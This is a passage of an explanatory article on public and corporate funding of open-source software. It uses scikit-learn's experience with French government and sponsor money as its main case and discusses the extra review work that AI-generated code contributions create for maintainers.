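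heise online's *Digital liberation* reports that politicians have discussed a European Sovereign Tech Fund of €10 billion, more than 800 times the German fund's first budget. The European Parliament has also backed the principle that software written with public money should be free for everyone to use. A fund that large would have to finance far more than maintenance, including new infrastructure, and would attract companies that wanted subsidies for their own products. Maintaining small libraries takes patience and a few good people, and most of them could not spend a sudden fortune well.

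### How scikit-learn kept its independence

scikit-learn, a widely used toolkit for finding patterns in data, shows what happens when a project accepts several kinds of money. Osborne interviewed 25 of its maintainers, sponsors and public funders between November 2021 and April 2023. Inria, the French national institute for computer science, has supported it since 2010 with about €1.5 million in salaries, grants and other help. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and the fashion house Chanel have paid €30,000 to €100,000 a year to join its consortium. In 2021 France's national AI strategy added a grant of €32 million for scikit-learn and related tools.

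The grant was more than 20 times what Inria had spent in over a decade, and it had political aims. Officials first asked the maintainers to expand into the kind of AI that PyTorch and TensorFlow support, so that France would have a "sovereign" alternative. The maintainers refused because it was not their speciality, and the officials dropped the request. The government also wanted free data analysis tools that would not compete with French companies, though good free tools usually compete with some existing product. Seventeen months after the announcement, the money had still not arrived.

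Private sponsors also caused problems for scikit-learn. One asked for changes to the project's instructions that the maintainers considered free advertising, and a dispute once ended a company's membership. To limit this influence, the project's rules let sponsors advise on its plans, but their committee cannot override a two-thirds majority of the maintainers. Nvidia, for example, pays a full-time maintainer to make scikit-learn run on its chips, work that the maintainers agreed to.

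Two sponsors feared that the grant would let the French government steer the project. Osborne's evidence suggests the government had little success, largely because the maintainers did not need the grant to survive. Inria and the consortium kept paying salaries, so the maintainers could refuse an official's request. A small project with no other income would find it harder to refuse, and a 17-month delay in payment might end it. Governments can reduce both risks by paying promptly and by requiring contributions from other sources, as France did when it demanded matching money. The interviews cover one successful project, so they cannot show how often public money has damaged weaker ones.

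### More code than people can check

Maintainers now need money to review changes made with AI. Zorz summarises a paper that six specialists wrote for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, in which they argue that AI tools make open-source software harder to maintain. Almost anyone can now submit a plausible change, but a trusted person still has to judge whether it is safe. Some submissions are poor, but others are valuable, such as the 72 security fixes that Google's CodeMender system contributed to open-source projects between April and October 2025.

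Suppose a project receives 100 proposed changes a month and each takes half an hour to review. That is 50 hours, which two volunteers can manage in their evenings. If AI tools raise the number to 300, review takes 150 hours, about one full-time job, even if the project accepts no more changes than before. AI can do part of the checking, as Valkey's reviewers have found, but a person has to decide when to trust it.

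Code contributed by companies has to be reviewed, so more of it does not always help a project. scikit-learn's community manager told Osborne that the largest technology companies' submissions were useful but created extra work, and that it would help more if those companies paid for a maintainer. Government grants for innovation create a similar problem, because new features also need reviewers. Public money would do more good if it paid experienced maintainers for several years to review other people's work. Companies have less reason to fund this review than to fund support for their own chips.

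Germany or the EU could judge grants for open-source software by how long security fixes wait for a maintainer's approval and how many serious mistakes reach users. Both measures are needed because a tired maintainer can shorten the wait by approving everything. The best comparison would be with similar projects that applied for a grant and narrowly missed it, and the measurements should continue for a year or two after the money ends.
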